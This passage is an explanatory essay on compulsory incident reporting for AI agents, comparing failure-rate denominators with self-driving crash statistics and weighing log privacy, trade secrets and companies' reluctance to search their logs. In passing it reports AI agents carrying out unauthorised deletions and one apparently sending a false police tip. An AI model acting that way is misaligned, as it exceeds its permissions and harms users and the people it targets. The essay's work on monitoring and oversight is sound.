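Nobody can tell from crash counts alone which of two companies is safer, because the rates also depend on mileage. Suppose one company reports 24 injury crashes over 30 million miles, a rate of 0.8 per million miles. A second company reports six crashes but does not publish its mileage. Its rate would be 0.3 per million miles if it drove 20 million miles, and 3 if it drove 2 million.

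Even with the mileage, a fair comparison with human drivers needs similar roads, weather and types of crash. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so a company that reports all of its own can look less safe than it is.

For agents, the closest equivalent would be compulsory reports of specific failures and of the number of runs in which each could have happened. One developer might report 40 unauthorised deletions in 2 million runs with permission to delete, or one in 50,000. Another might report 10 in 100,000 such runs, or one in 10,000, which is five times the rate despite fewer deletions. If the second developer instead divided its 10 deletions by 50 million ordinary chats, its rate would appear to be one in 5 million.

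Companies could count these runs automatically, since the harness already checks permissions. Agreeing on what counts as a run would be harder. One agent may finish in two minutes, while another works for a week and carries out thousands of actions, so the number of attempted deletions might be a better denominator than the number of runs.

Car crashes are also easier to notice than many agent failures, and a reporting law can't change that. A collision usually leaves a damaged car, and often a driver who will call the police. Compulsory reports of agent failures would therefore probably work fairly well for deleted databases but poorly for silent degradation.

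### Privacy, trade secrets and the incentive not to look

The most useful logs are also the most sensitive. A trace of the dentist job could include the patient's emails, calendar and medical details. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports should contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and a description of its tools, and that companies should keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. This seems a sensible compromise, because the public can learn that the harness cut off an email without learning why the patient was seeing a dentist.

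Keeping logs longer makes investigations easier but increases the damage if somebody steals them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. If a customer's agent had sent the false police tip under the 30-day policy, the trace could have been deleted long before day 81. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for riskier work, such as jobs in which an agent can spend money.

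Trade secrets are easier to protect, because an investigator can examine a harness or run a model on the company's premises without publishing the code. But Ezell and colleagues point out that regulators may lack the technical expertise to do this, and that private investigations need a way to inform the public, such as regular summaries of trends. An outside organisation can supply some of that expertise, and according to Mills, Anthropic has commissioned one to examine its models' behaviour.

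Companies' incentive not to search their logs is probably the hardest problem. A company that searches thoroughly will find more failures than a careless competitor, and if it publishes them, it will get worse press. It may also create evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic's disclosures brought it criticism from the police and unflattering coverage. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's incident showed that such failures were possible.

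Even with automated monitoring, people still need to search for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, which more mature high-risk industries routinely use as evidence.

A reporting rule could reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly by requiring every company to publish how many runs it reviewed as well as the failures it found. Ten failures in a review of a million runs would then look better than none in a review of 50. A regulator could also choose a random sample of runs for the company to check, so that the company couldn't avoid its riskiest products. Aviation's voluntary reporting system gives people who report promptly some protection from penalties. Similar protection for AI companies would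 have to exclude serious harm, or a company could use a quick report to escape responsibility for a failure it should have prevented.
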